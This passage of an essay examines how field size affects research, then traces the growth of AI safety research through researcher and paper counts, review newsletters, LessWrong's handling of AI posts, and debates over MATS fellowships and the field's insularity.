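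These newcomers had apparently stayed away while the star was alive. Azoulay and his colleagues think that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader, and that the leader's allies sometimes keep them out even after the leader's death. One death hardly changes the number of people in a field, so crowding in Nielsen's sense doesn't explain the result. If anything, the result suggests a disadvantage of small fields. One person can dominate a group of 50 much more easily than a group of 5,000, and an outsider might find it harder to contribute to the smaller group. However, Azoulay and his colleagues measured influence by citations, and a paper that attracts more citations doesn't necessarily add more knowledge.

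### Does work in a small field get more attention?

In a small enough field, everyone can read everything. Nielsen remembers a colleague going to a conference in 1996, almost the only one on quantum computing at the time. The colleague came back amazed to have met a physicist, John Preskill, who had read all of the papers.

It doesn't follow that each paper had more readers. Suppose that every researcher writes three papers a year and can read 250.

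| Researchers | Papers a year | Share each person reads | Average readers per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 100% | 50 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 17% | 83 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.7% | 83 |

The average paper has more readers in the larger fields, because each newcomer reads papers as well as writing them. Once a field is too large to read in full, the average stays at 250 divided by three, or about 83 readers. As the field grows further, the share of it that has read any given paper falls.

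But attention is spread unequally around that average. Chu and Evans found that famous papers receive a larger share of citations in larger fields, and the same may be true of reading. If half of all reading in the field of 5,000 went to the top 1% of papers, those papers would have over 4,000 readers each, and the rest would have about 42. Compared with a paper in the field of 50, an ordinary paper would then have slightly fewer readers, and a top paper about 80 times as many.

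A very small field is usually worse for someone who needs a job. Its members may have their colleagues' full attention but get almost none from anyone else. Nielsen told Zuegel that universities and funders who count citations push researchers towards fashionable topics, because a person who shares a topic with only one or two others will look unsuccessful. When he was starting out, physicists often asked him whether quantum computing was physics at all. He calls the job market of the late 1990s grim, and says that even people now famous in the field had trouble finding posts.

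### Does it feel more useful?

Nielsen's remark about tiny dreams is mostly about how research feels, which he discusses more than marginal value. In another comment that Rice quotes, he says that competition can be motivating if the pool is small enough for it to be friendly. He hates finding 17 people all trying to do the same thing, when it doesn't even feel important because so many people are doing it.

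He acted on this preference in 2007, when he gave up a tenured position in quantum computing to promote open science, which encourages researchers to share papers, data and code freely. He estimated that a few hundred people were working full-time on the theory of quantum computing, and arguably nobody on open science. He told Zierler that he likes to feel "a little bit more on my own", which he described as partly a matter of taste.

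The move also left Nielsen without colleagues who worked on related things, which he found hard. He lived mainly on his savings for several years. He decided he wasn't very good at advocacy, although he was proud to have helped turn a vague subject into one that other people could take up.

Accounts like these come from people who chose small fields and did well in them. Pioneers who enjoy working alone will be disappointed when many others join, whereas people who like conferences and large teams may join only at that point. If so, the average member might be just as happy after the field has grown, even though every pioneer is less happy. Settling this would take surveys that followed the same people as their field grew and also included newcomers, not just interviews with pioneers.

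How useful researchers feel is also an unreliable guide to how useful they are. A person in a field of 50 might see themselves as responsible for 2% of its progress, and one in a field of 5,000 for 0.02%. But if total value grows in proportion to the number of researchers, both add the same amount. People in the larger field can also see that somebody else would soon have done their work, while those in the smaller one may never find out that a stranger in another country was about to publish the same result.

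Feeling crowded could still affect the work. If crowding makes researchers share less, as Nielsen believes, each will waste more time rediscovering what others know, and the field will benefit less from having more members.

### What small fields lack

Gwern's *'small groups' directory* lists examples of scenius, such as the Bloomsbury Group. Gwern observes that such groups often made easy discoveries that earlier generations had missed. The directory includes only successful groups, so it can't show how often small groups succeed. Gwern also describes these groups as highly competitive. If that is right, they differed from crowded fields in how closely their members communicated, and perhaps in how friendly the competition was.

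Young fields may simply have more easy discoveries left. Zuegel reminded Nielsen of Paul Dirac's remark that in the 1920s, just after the discovery of quantum mechanics, second-rate physicists could easily do first-rate work. If so, it helps to enter a field early, but keeping the field small would only delay the loss of that advantage, because fifty people would eventually use up the easy discoveries too.

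A large field has more people to catch mistakes. In a field of 50, there may be only one other person who could repeat a difficult experiment, and that person may be a friend of the original researcher or have no time. More researchers also produce more results to check, so the average paper in a large field may get no more scrutiny than one in a small field. But if thousands of people build on a result that is wrong, somebody's work will probably fail because of it, and that person will have a good reason to find out why.

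Larger groups also know more. Nielsen quotes a writer on mathematics who argues that a large group has knowledge that one or two people lack, including small tricks that work on particular kinds of problem. Someone in the group might see at once that a step is false, when a person working alone would take weeks or months to discover it. Nielsen himself has argued that scientists have many unsolved problems that somebody else could help with, if the two could find each other. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs, and 5,000 people form about 12.5 million. The extra pairs may bring increasing returns, but finding the right person also gets harder as the group grows.

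A large field can also try more approaches at once. If a serious attempt at a problem takes five people, 50 people can make ten attempts and 5,000 can make a thousand. But the 5,000 might all crowd into the same ten approaches, especially if supporters of the leading approach decide who gets funded. Nielsen compares giving them that power to letting employees of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, conduct performance reviews at Netflix. He would rather let rival schools develop separately for a while, as with the competing theories of quantum gravity. He is also interested in grant lotteries, in which reviewers reject only the hopeless proposals and winners are drawn at random from the rest. New Zealand's health research funder has tried this.

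A large field might keep some of the advantages of a small one by forming smaller groups within it. Rice wonders whether people who miss the old AI safety community could start a small subfield of AI safety. In his conversation with Zuegel, Nielsen speculated that science might benefit from small units that meet often, much as the urban writer Jane Jacobs thought that short city blocks helped people mix.

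The size of a field can be a poor guide to how many people share a particular problem. While quantum computing was growing in the 2000s, Nielsen spent several years trying to describe it in terms of the geometry of curved spaces. When he left to work on open science, he expected the idea to die, even though hundreds of theorists remained in the field. Six or seven years later, he received an email from Leonard Susskind, a Stanford physicist who was using the idea to study black holes.

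## Can one person still follow AI safety research?

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm that nobody intended. From 2016 to 2021, one person, writing as Larks, reviewed the field's output every year while also working a job. A team produced the latest yearly survey using its own software, and the draft ran to about 80 pages even though it covered only technical research. The field has clearly grown since Larks's reviews, but estimates of how much vary enormously because some people count staff, some count conference papers, and some count anything that could be called safety.

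### Counting researchers

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time people make one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

For the later estimate, he searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, looked at their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. He found 70 technical organisations and 45 others.

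The total grew by about 40% a year. Some existing organisations must have expanded, but some of the growth may come from others that he counted for the first time. Non-technical organisations founded before 2022 have about 250 FTEs in his 2025 data, compared with 100 for all non-technical organisations in his 2022 estimate.

McAleese also fitted curves to his technical data from 2010 to 2025, which give growth of 24% a year in the number of organisations and 21% in FTEs. The FTE figure could be too low because his list has only one staff number for each organisation. If he applied that number to every year since the organisation opened, he would have overstated the early size of the field.

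The 2025 total overcounts some researchers and omits others. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He also leaves out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and critics think this omission matters more than the overcounting.

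Company staff are the hardest to classify. McAleese counts 90 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by the research company Arb, estimates that over 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting models so that they behave as intended. Much of this work is ordinary product development. Counting it as safety research would nearly double the size of the technical field.

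### Counting conference papers

In 2026, a project funded by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, counted the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Its creators gave a language model the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019. The model sorted the papers into four groups: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

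The last two columns of the table apply the coverage formula to someone who reads 250 papers a year at half an hour each.

| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Coverage | Hours to read every safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 100% | 5 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 100% | 13 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 100% | 16 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 100% | 24 |
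| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 100% | 51 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 68% | 185 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 34% | 372 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 25% | 500 |

Until 2023, one person could comfortably read every safety paper at these conferences. By 2026 the same person could read only a quarter of them, and that year's NeurIPS was still to come. The number of safety papers doubled about every 11 months from 2019 to 2025, whereas the scientific literature as a whole has doubled about every 14 years since the 1950s.

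The conferences also grew, but that explains only a small part of the rise. If safety had kept its 2019 share of papers, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025, not 744.

Even a specialist may no longer be able to read every paper in the largest subfield of AI safety. Someone who reads 250 papers a year could fully cover a subfield with at most a quarter of the 2026 papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 28% of the safety papers across all years. If it had the same share in 2026, it produced about 280 papers, slightly too many for that reader. The same reader could still cover alignment training, the next largest subfield at 20%.

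These figures leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Researchers in AI control, for example, look for ways to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to cause harm. The language model found only nine control papers in eight years of conferences, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year. (The language model may have put some control papers under monitoring, which is a separate subfield.)

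A change in vocabulary could also make the growth look faster than it was. The language model saw only titles and abstracts, so a paper on an old subject might count as safety once researchers started describing the subject that way. The 2023 shallow review complained that people were misusing the word "alignment", which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, because it attracted money and goodwill.

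### Who writes and funds the papers

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers at conferences rose 15-fold, while McAleese's count of full-time-equivalent technical researchers doubled. People he didn't count probably wrote most of the additional papers, since it's unlikely that each researcher became seven times as productive.

The affiliations and acknowledgements of safety papers in the conference data were checked against a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did, or 16%. The check probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the overall pattern. Dedicated safety organisations are publishing more each year, but most of the growth comes from outside them.

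So a reader can't follow the field by watching a few well-known organisations. Larks's reviews covered the field one organisation at a time, and that approach would now miss most of the conference papers.

The field's total funding is harder to find out. The 2023 shallow review listed the resources behind many projects, but it often gave the budget of a whole organisation. Redwood Research's $5.3 million appears under more than one project, so adding up the entries would count it repeatedly. The 2024 edition said that tracking who had funded what was hard, and the 2025 edition published no funding figures. Some organisations couldn't provide any. Larks reported in 2021 that the Future of Humanity Institute couldn't share its finances because Oxford University had banned it from fundraising.

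Acknowledgements show who funded a paper, but not how much they gave. Of the conference safety papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. These counts overrepresent funders who support academic papers compared with those who pay for policy work or give organisations money for general use.

### Two wider counts

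The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses a much broader definition of safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 315%, doubling about every two and a half years.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) takes a narrower view of the subject but looks beyond academic publishing, focusing on preprints and on posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers share ideas. The number of these preprints and posts grew from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022.

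| Count | What it includes | Items a year, around 2022 | Coverage by someone who reads 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Safety papers at three conferences | 48 | 100% |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum posts and selected preprints | Over 400 | Less than 63% |
| ETO | All safety-related articles with an English title or abstract | 5,000 (average for 2017–2022) | 5% |

ETO's total is so large mainly because it includes work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. In the conference data, most of that work falls into other groups. ETO also draws on a database of articles from everywhere, not just three conferences that reject most submissions.

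The best count depends on the reader's interests. Someone who worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control can skip most research on gender bias, so 5% is much too pessimistic for them. But 100% is too optimistic, because in 2022 they would also have wanted to read the Alignment Forum.

### A map of the field in 2022

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to help newcomers find their way around a literature spread over preprints, blogs, forum posts, talks and shared documents. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints, as well as books, interview transcripts, wiki pages and blogs.

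Kirchner and colleagues then looked for subfields without defining them in advance. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects had similar numbers. A standard procedure called k-means sorted the articles into five clusters, and the researchers looked at who wrote most in each cluster before naming it.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Most prolific author |
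|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
| Agent alignment | Systems that take actions in an environment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) |
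| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

Different people dominated different clusters, even though the data that k-means sorted did not include authors' names. This suggests that the clusters reflect real specialities. The fact that there were five is not evidence of real divisions in the field, because the user chooses how many clusters k-means returns. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly as preprints, so a reader who followed only one would have missed whole subfields.

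Some researchers were still generalists. Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters. Most people had written fewer than five articles in total, which is too few to show much about how broadly they worked.

The growth curve is less certain than the clusters. In the first version of the data, the number of preprints dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed recent papers, since they had started from someone else's 2020 list. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment preprints from other AI papers that those preprints cited, then ran it on arXiv's AI section. It found 4,621 more papers, over six times as many as they had collected by hand, and the drop disappeared.

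However, given one alignment paper and one of the cited AI papers, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues added only papers that scored above a strict cut-off, but that section of arXiv is so large that even a small error rate would let in many irrelevant papers. The revised count may therefore be too high, though the original was probably too low.

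Their map was soon out of date. It has no separate cluster for interpretability, which was the largest subfield at the conferences from 2023. One author of the 2023 shallow review wrote that the active lines of research had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. If so, the burden of knowledge may have grown much less than the number of papers. A newcomer in 2023 could have skipped much of what someone had needed to know in 2018, while a researcher who took a few years off would have had to learn the field again.

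### Larks's annual reviews

Larks wrote each review for donors, comparing what safety organisations had published during the year with how much money they had, much as a financial analyst might assess companies. Larks summarised individual papers, often with a blunt opinion, and hoped that someone who had ignored the field all year could read the review and donate sensibly.

By 2021 the review was so long that Larks advised against reading it from start to finish. It began with an apology to everyone whose work it had overlooked. Larks blamed the omissions on a lack of time, and mentioned a job, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games. Larks had also built up many conflicts of interest, some confidential, and told readers to assume there might be one with any organisation in the review.

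That was the last of the six reviews. Larks later explained that they had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and that it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews got plenty of votes, but so did posts that had taken far less effort. Some donors said they had benefited, though occasionally years afterwards. Larks found out only much later that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the reviews in public.

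The field's growth would have made the work more painful, but it doesn't explain the lack of feedback, since a review of a small field can also get little feedback. After Larks stopped, someone at Manifund, a funding platform, offered to consider paying for reviews of 2022 and 2023. A similar offer a few years earlier might have kept the series going longer.

### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah tried to cover the field weekly in the Alignment Newsletter, which he first sent out on 9 April 2018 while he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He summarised new papers and posts, added his opinion, and kept all the summaries in a public spreadsheet.

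In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) reported that each issue took him about 15 hours. That came to 700 or 800 hours over the year, although he would have spent about half of them reading and summarising papers anyway. The newsletter had 889 subscribers, while he estimated that there were only 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers. He couldn't work out why most of the other readers had subscribed.

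He already expected to fall behind. The amount he wanted to cover had risen a lot in one year, especially after the Alignment Forum opened. He planned to keep adding every link to the spreadsheet, but not to summarise them all. Deciding whether to include a paper took him about five minutes, while reading and summarising it took far longer. At that speed, one person could still sort through all 999 conference safety papers from 2026 in about 83 hours, or two working weeks, but reading them would take more than 12 weeks.

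Shah didn't think working on the newsletter full-time would solve the problem, because the newsletter would become about twice as long and people already didn't read all of it. He also thought a researcher like him could do more good with extra research than with extra summaries. Like Larks, he had little idea how much he was helping. He got a comment on the content about once every three or four weeks.

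Rohin Shah first tried sharing the work. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced a team of eight active summarisers, all of whom could be paid, and a separate publisher. This worked for a while. The newsletter had slipped to once a fortnight in the summer of 2019, but with the new contributors it became weekly again.

By 2021, however, over half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again writing most of them himself. Shah (2021) reported in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* that each issue covered fewer articles than it had two years earlier, although the field was producing more. He had become more selective because his views about alignment had settled, and he didn't blame overload. He chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of the subject. He warned that the newsletter was no longer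 as good an overview of the field, and that other researchers would have chosen quite different papers.

Shah's explanation is plausible, but the growth of the field may have contributed more than he thought. Someone with firm opinions can still summarise everything if there are only ten papers a month. Once there are too many, they have to leave some out, and it's easy to choose based on their opinions. Shah himself wrote that Larks's 2020 review was "a stark demonstration" of how much work the newsletter didn't cover.

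The Alignment Newsletter stopped in the summer of 2022. In issue 172, Shah, by then at DeepMind, apologised for a long gap and said he had been very busy and was also a bit tired of writing it. He intended to resume but wouldn't promise to publish every week. Robert Miles recorded an audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, whose last episode is issue 173, from 21 July 2022.

Larks and Shah both stopped before the steepest growth in conference papers. The Alignment Forum and preprints had already become too much to read in full, but the three conferences published only 31 safety papers in 2021 and 48 in 2022, which a determined reader could have finished in a few days. Their own reasons for stopping, such as tiredness, other work and doubts about whether anyone benefited, therefore deserve to be taken seriously.

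*Hiatus EA and LW post summaries* announced a pause of about four to six months in a similar project, a series that summarised posts from the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The person who ran it had taken a new job managing research on AI governance. People who know a field well enough to summarise it are also good candidates for other jobs in it, and a growing field has more of those jobs.

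### From reviews to indexes

The shallow reviews, published every year since 2023, have more modest aims. They sort technical research into *agendas*, groups of papers and people with similar methods or goals, and give each one a short description with links to recent work and often to criticism. The 2023 edition was meant to be searched rather than read through. It warned that nobody had read all of the material, "including us", and that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

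That edition had about 200 links. The 2024 edition had about 300 and took around an hour per entry. The 2025 edition had about 800 and took about two hours for each of some 70 agendas. That is 140 hours, or roughly ten minutes per link, not counting time spent on collecting and editing. Shah spent at least five times as long on his newsletter in its first year, when the field was much smaller.

The jump from 300 links to 800 exaggerates the field's growth in that year. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the search was also more thorough. The review estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into only 360. Even if the field had doubled, as conference safety papers did from 2024 to 2025, there would have been 600 links, and the more thorough search would have to account for the other 200.

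For the 2025 edition, they gathered every Alignment Forum post, all of LessWrong's posts about AI, preprints that mentioned certain phrases, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. This produced over 3,000 candidate links. Software helped them collect and sort these, but it missed so much that they checked the remaining candidates by hand. They also asked an AI system to improve their list of agendas, but weren't impressed. They then had ten friends review the draft and asked 50 researchers to look at the parts they knew best.

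Some errors still got through. A member of AE Studio complained that the three papers in the company's entry had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, and the link to it didn't work. The authors had written the review themselves but used a language model to extract details such as titles. Someone who knew the work spotted the mistake immediately, but newcomers, who are part of the index's intended audience, would have had no reason to suspect it.

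The index also covers less than Larks did. It leaves out policy, strategy and the misuse of AI, and by its own account mostly captures work already clear enough to write up as a paper. It predicts that the field will eventually grow too large to list in such detail by hand, even with help from language models. When a reader of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* offered to help with future editions, one of its authors replied that they were thinking of updating it continuously instead of once a year, and would discuss it "once we've recovered".

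## How has growth changed the communities around AI safety and effective altruism?

By 2022, Larks and Shah had both stopped reviewing AI safety research, and readers of LessWrong were complaining that they couldn't keep up either. LessWrong is a discussion site about rationality, which its members understand as ways of thinking that reliably lead to true beliefs and good decisions. Many AI safety researchers post there, and everything on the more selective Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

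In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (October 2022), Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, described the growth in AI posts on the site. LessWrong sorts posts under a few broad tags, such as AI, Rationality, World Modeling (how things work) and Practical. In 2021, no tag covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022, the number of AI posts rose sharply, while the numbers for most other tags stayed about the same. People were still writing about rationality, but the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

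One commenter counted the posts from the previous six months and found that only about 25% were related to AI, though they may have used a narrower definition than the tag does. Popular posts stay on the front page longer, so AI posts could fill it even if they were a minority of all posts.

Raemon put the rise down to several things that happened at about the same time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first AI safety organisations, published two very bleak posts about humanity's chances. Impressive new AI systems came out, and programmes that trained alignment researchers began to produce full-time workers. One undergraduate, who had written six posts about AI safety in six months after writing one in the previous four years, said the new AI systems hadn't changed their views much. They were writing more because they had found funding and internships that hadn't existed before.

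### Reading lists and filters

Raemon considered AI the world's most urgent problem and didn't want to discourage people from working on it. But readers with other interests might leave. Raemon also thought AI researchers needed rationality more than most, because their subject raises many philosophical and political questions that are hard to think about clearly.

The site's main introduction to rationality was a collection of about 400 posts, most of them from Yudkowsky's series, the Sequences. At ten minutes each, they would take 67 hours to read. The team put together a selection that a newcomer could finish in a weekend, and began to feature other old series in turn on the front page. They also limited random recommendations from the archives to posts on rationality and world modelling.

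Commenters disagreed about whether AI safety researchers needed to read the Sequences. One, who had not read most of them, thought that telling every alignment researcher to read them was harmful, and had talented friends who entered the field with mixed feelings about that style of writing. A member who had been there since the beginning said that the Sequences' assumptions about the brain had aged badly since the success of neural networks. If these two are right, newcomers could skip much of the reading list, and the burden of knowledge is smaller than the list suggests.

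LessWrong readers could already raise or lower the ranking of posts with any tag, but several commenters hadn't known this. *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, from January 2023, announced clearer controls. Readers could now hide a tag, halve its posts' karma (the points from readers' votes) or add 25 points to each post. For anyone who hadn't chosen their own settings, the site added 10 points to every post on rationality or world modelling. A rationality post with 5 points would then rank above an AI post with 12 published at the same time, but the bonus would make hardly any difference to a post that already had 100.

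The filters relied on tags, but new posts could go for hours without one, so people who had hidden AI posts still saw plenty of them. The team began using a language model to tag posts.

### How readers and newcomers responded

One commenter on Raemon's post said they couldn't read all the AI posts, so they read almost none and visited the site less. They said most posts didn't cite earlier work, so when one looked familiar, they couldn't tell whether the writer had something new to say, was explaining an old idea better or had reinvented it without knowing, and they usually gave up. They suggested that people writing AI posts should state what they are building on and what is new.

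Others found the subject itself hard to read about. A non-technical reader in a rural area said it caused them severe anxiety, and that they had hidden the AI tag and nearly blocked the whole site. Another had started with a small penalty on AI posts, raised it to the maximum, then hidden the tag, and was now adding it by hand to AI posts that lacked it. But one person who used the site every day for its AI posts wanted to see only those, because everything else was a distraction.

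Filters can help all of these readers, but they do less for writers. One commenter with no interest in technical AI safety felt "skittish" about posting on other subjects because nobody else seemed to be doing it. Another warned that people would happily sort themselves into niches if the site let them, and that the site would lose some of its richness.

Some of the commenters were new. One, who described themselves as a hardcore rationalist, found the site slightly unfocused but didn't feel less welcome. Another, who had moved from psychology to machine learning, arrived through a Twitter thread and suggested work on public education, policy and diversity in technology companies. They apologised after realising that they were on "a niche philosophy forum, with its own subculture", but a regular commenter told them to stay and argue.

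These comments are a poor guide to what most readers thought. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and readers who had already left because of the AI posts probably never saw the question.

New LessWrong users also face checks that established members don't. The team reviews each new user's first post or comment before it appears, and announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that, with more people arriving, it would publish those it rejected, usually with a reason. Under the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, established members could use a language model as an assistant, but first-time writers could not include any AI-written text. A new member who read the rejections to learn the rules wrote in *A letter to the Editor* that they were surprised how many posts the moderators had rejected because they knew or suspected a language model had written them.

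### From forum posts to fellowships

In its early years, AI safety had few readers outside its own circle. Transformer reports that until quite recently most academics thought the field very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Researchers in the field saw little reason to write for outsiders. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were busy.

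Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and many people try to enter through fellowships. Ryan Kidd of the mentoring programme MATS gave figures in late 2025, in *AI safety undervalues founders* and the discussion below it. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. It at first accepted every mentor who applied, but accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for the winter of 2026. Applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the ratio of applicants to working researchers doubles about every two years.

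Growth of 1.8-fold a year comes to about sixfold over three years, much less than the 20-fold rise that Transformer reports. MATS's cohorts grew between 2022 and 2025 even though its acceptance rate fell almost eightfold. With only six times as many applicants, they would have shrunk, so applications must have risen faster than 1.8-fold a year for at least part of that time.

Fellowships suit students better than people with established careers. A software engineer with more than ten years' experience, three children and a house in the country wrote on LessWrong in 2022 that they could probably learn to do AI research, but would have to start again without the salary their experience earned them. That fits Myers's finding that scientists need a lot of money to change direction even slightly.

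MATS has tried to produce researchers who know more than one narrow topic. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) describes a "T-model" of training, in which fellows survey the literature broadly, study one part of it in depth and learn how to judge evidence. By 2025, however, Kidd thought the average fellow spent far more time on experiments, and less on reading about the field's overall strategy, than fellows had three years earlier. MATS had often run strategy workshops and reading groups, but they weren't popular. Newcomers to AI safety seem to be narrower than their predecessors, as newcomers to mathematics were after the Soviet results arrived.

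Specialist meetings have also appeared. *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding* mentions a technical safety conference in Tokyo, far from the field's usual centres. Another conference, ILIAD, brings together people who work on the theory of alignment, a group close to the small subfield that Rice had in mind.

### Did growth attract the wrong people?

In 2023, critics' three main complaints about programmes like MATS were that they were training more researchers than there were jobs, that some of those researchers would end up making AI more powerful instead of safer, and that too many naive or deferential newcomers would lower the standard of thinking. MATS called these concerns real and important.

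By late 2025 Kidd was less sympathetic to the worry about diluting the field, and wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he didn't really understand it. He argued that fellowships and funders could keep their standards high, and that forums could change how they moderated posts. If all else failed, funders could slow the field's growth by giving out less money. Kidd, who acknowledged a conflict of interest, wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years.

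A commenter who had assessed grant applications replied that keeping people out is harder than it sounds. Applicants who think they deserve a place will learn to look like the people who get in, which makes every application less informative. Some will push for lower standards, as the commenter thought had happened at elite universities. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* describes a similar danger in a parable. Each new subject helps defend a king's realm against foreign enemies but not against plotters at home, and a rival noble poisons him.

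The commenter also said that the typical MATS fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of the fellows now couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd denied this. He said that mentors' ratings, scores on a coding test and the jobs fellows went on to had all improved.

Kidd and the commenter agreed about much of what had happened. Mentors increasingly wanted people who were good at machine-learning experiments, and MATS had become better at finding them, so the ratings went up. Kidd saw this as progress. The commenter thought it mostly supplied staff to AI companies, which the commenter held responsible for the danger. Jobs at these companies are now among the best paid and most prestigious in the world.

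The ratings and the acceptance rate don't show whether the new applicants cared about AI risk or about their careers. The ratings measure what mentors want, and the acceptance rate fell because applications outgrew places, which would have happened in either case. Kidd also believed that the share of more theoretically inclined fellows had fallen, while their number had probably risen as the programme grew. Disruptive papers follow the same pattern in the large fields that Chu and Evans studied.

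In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth complains about the problems people choose. He imagines two newcomers on short grants. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even if something has tampered with the sensors that people use to check on it. She discovers how hard this is, sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He soon has some modest results, feels that he is making progress and gets more funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field will work on easier problems, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

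Alice might have given up in a field of 20 people too, but according to Wentworth, growth changed who joined. Most recruits in recent years had come through university effective altruism clubs, and he thinks typical science and engineering undergraduates don't know enough to make progress on the hardest problems. He would look for people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

Wentworth mostly assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones, and links to other essays for the argument. So even if he is right about how a field drifts towards easier work, the essay doesn't show that the drift has done any harm. Of two people who later reviewed it for LessWrong, one found his account of recruitment insightful. The other said that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he complains about is people sensibly choosing problems they can make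 progress on.

### The opposite complaint

While these critics think AI safety lets in too many people, Transformer argues that it is still too closed. Researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them live with, date and employ each other. Much of their funding comes from funders with ties to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving, has spent over $205 million since January 2024 on groups that work on the effects of advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges.

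Much of the field's work comes out as preprints or LessWrong posts that have had no independent review. Companies do review their researchers' papers, but a former OpenAI employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. A former researcher there said that claims about the good AI will do had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

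The Alignment Forum is also hard to join, because authors have to earn the trust of existing members and a job in alignment isn't enough. People were already unhappy about this in 2022. A commenter on Raemon's post found that only about 15% of the people who had recently written about AI on LessWrong were members of the Alignment Forum. An alignment researcher added that some newcomers had spent months on a paper and then couldn't get their post about it onto the forum.

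Transformer gives two examples of the harm this may do. Researchers who study language processing say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, often rediscover methods that already exist. A group of critics compared research on whether AI systems scheme against their users with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. They worried that a small, tight-knit set of authors who already fear rogue AI might be too quick to see signs of it in their results.

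The rediscovered methods are stronger evidence than the friendships and shared funders, because anyone can compare a new method with an old one. The friendships and funders show only how a bias could arise. The complaint about rediscovery resembles that of the LessWrong reader who couldn't tell whether a post was new because it cited nothing.

Sending more work to academic conferences might not help much. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fast ones take about three months. In AI, a result can be out of date by then. Reviewing is unpaid, and some overworked academics use ChatGPT to do it. ICML, one of the three conferences in the BlueDot count, has condemned the practice.

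### Can both complaints be right?

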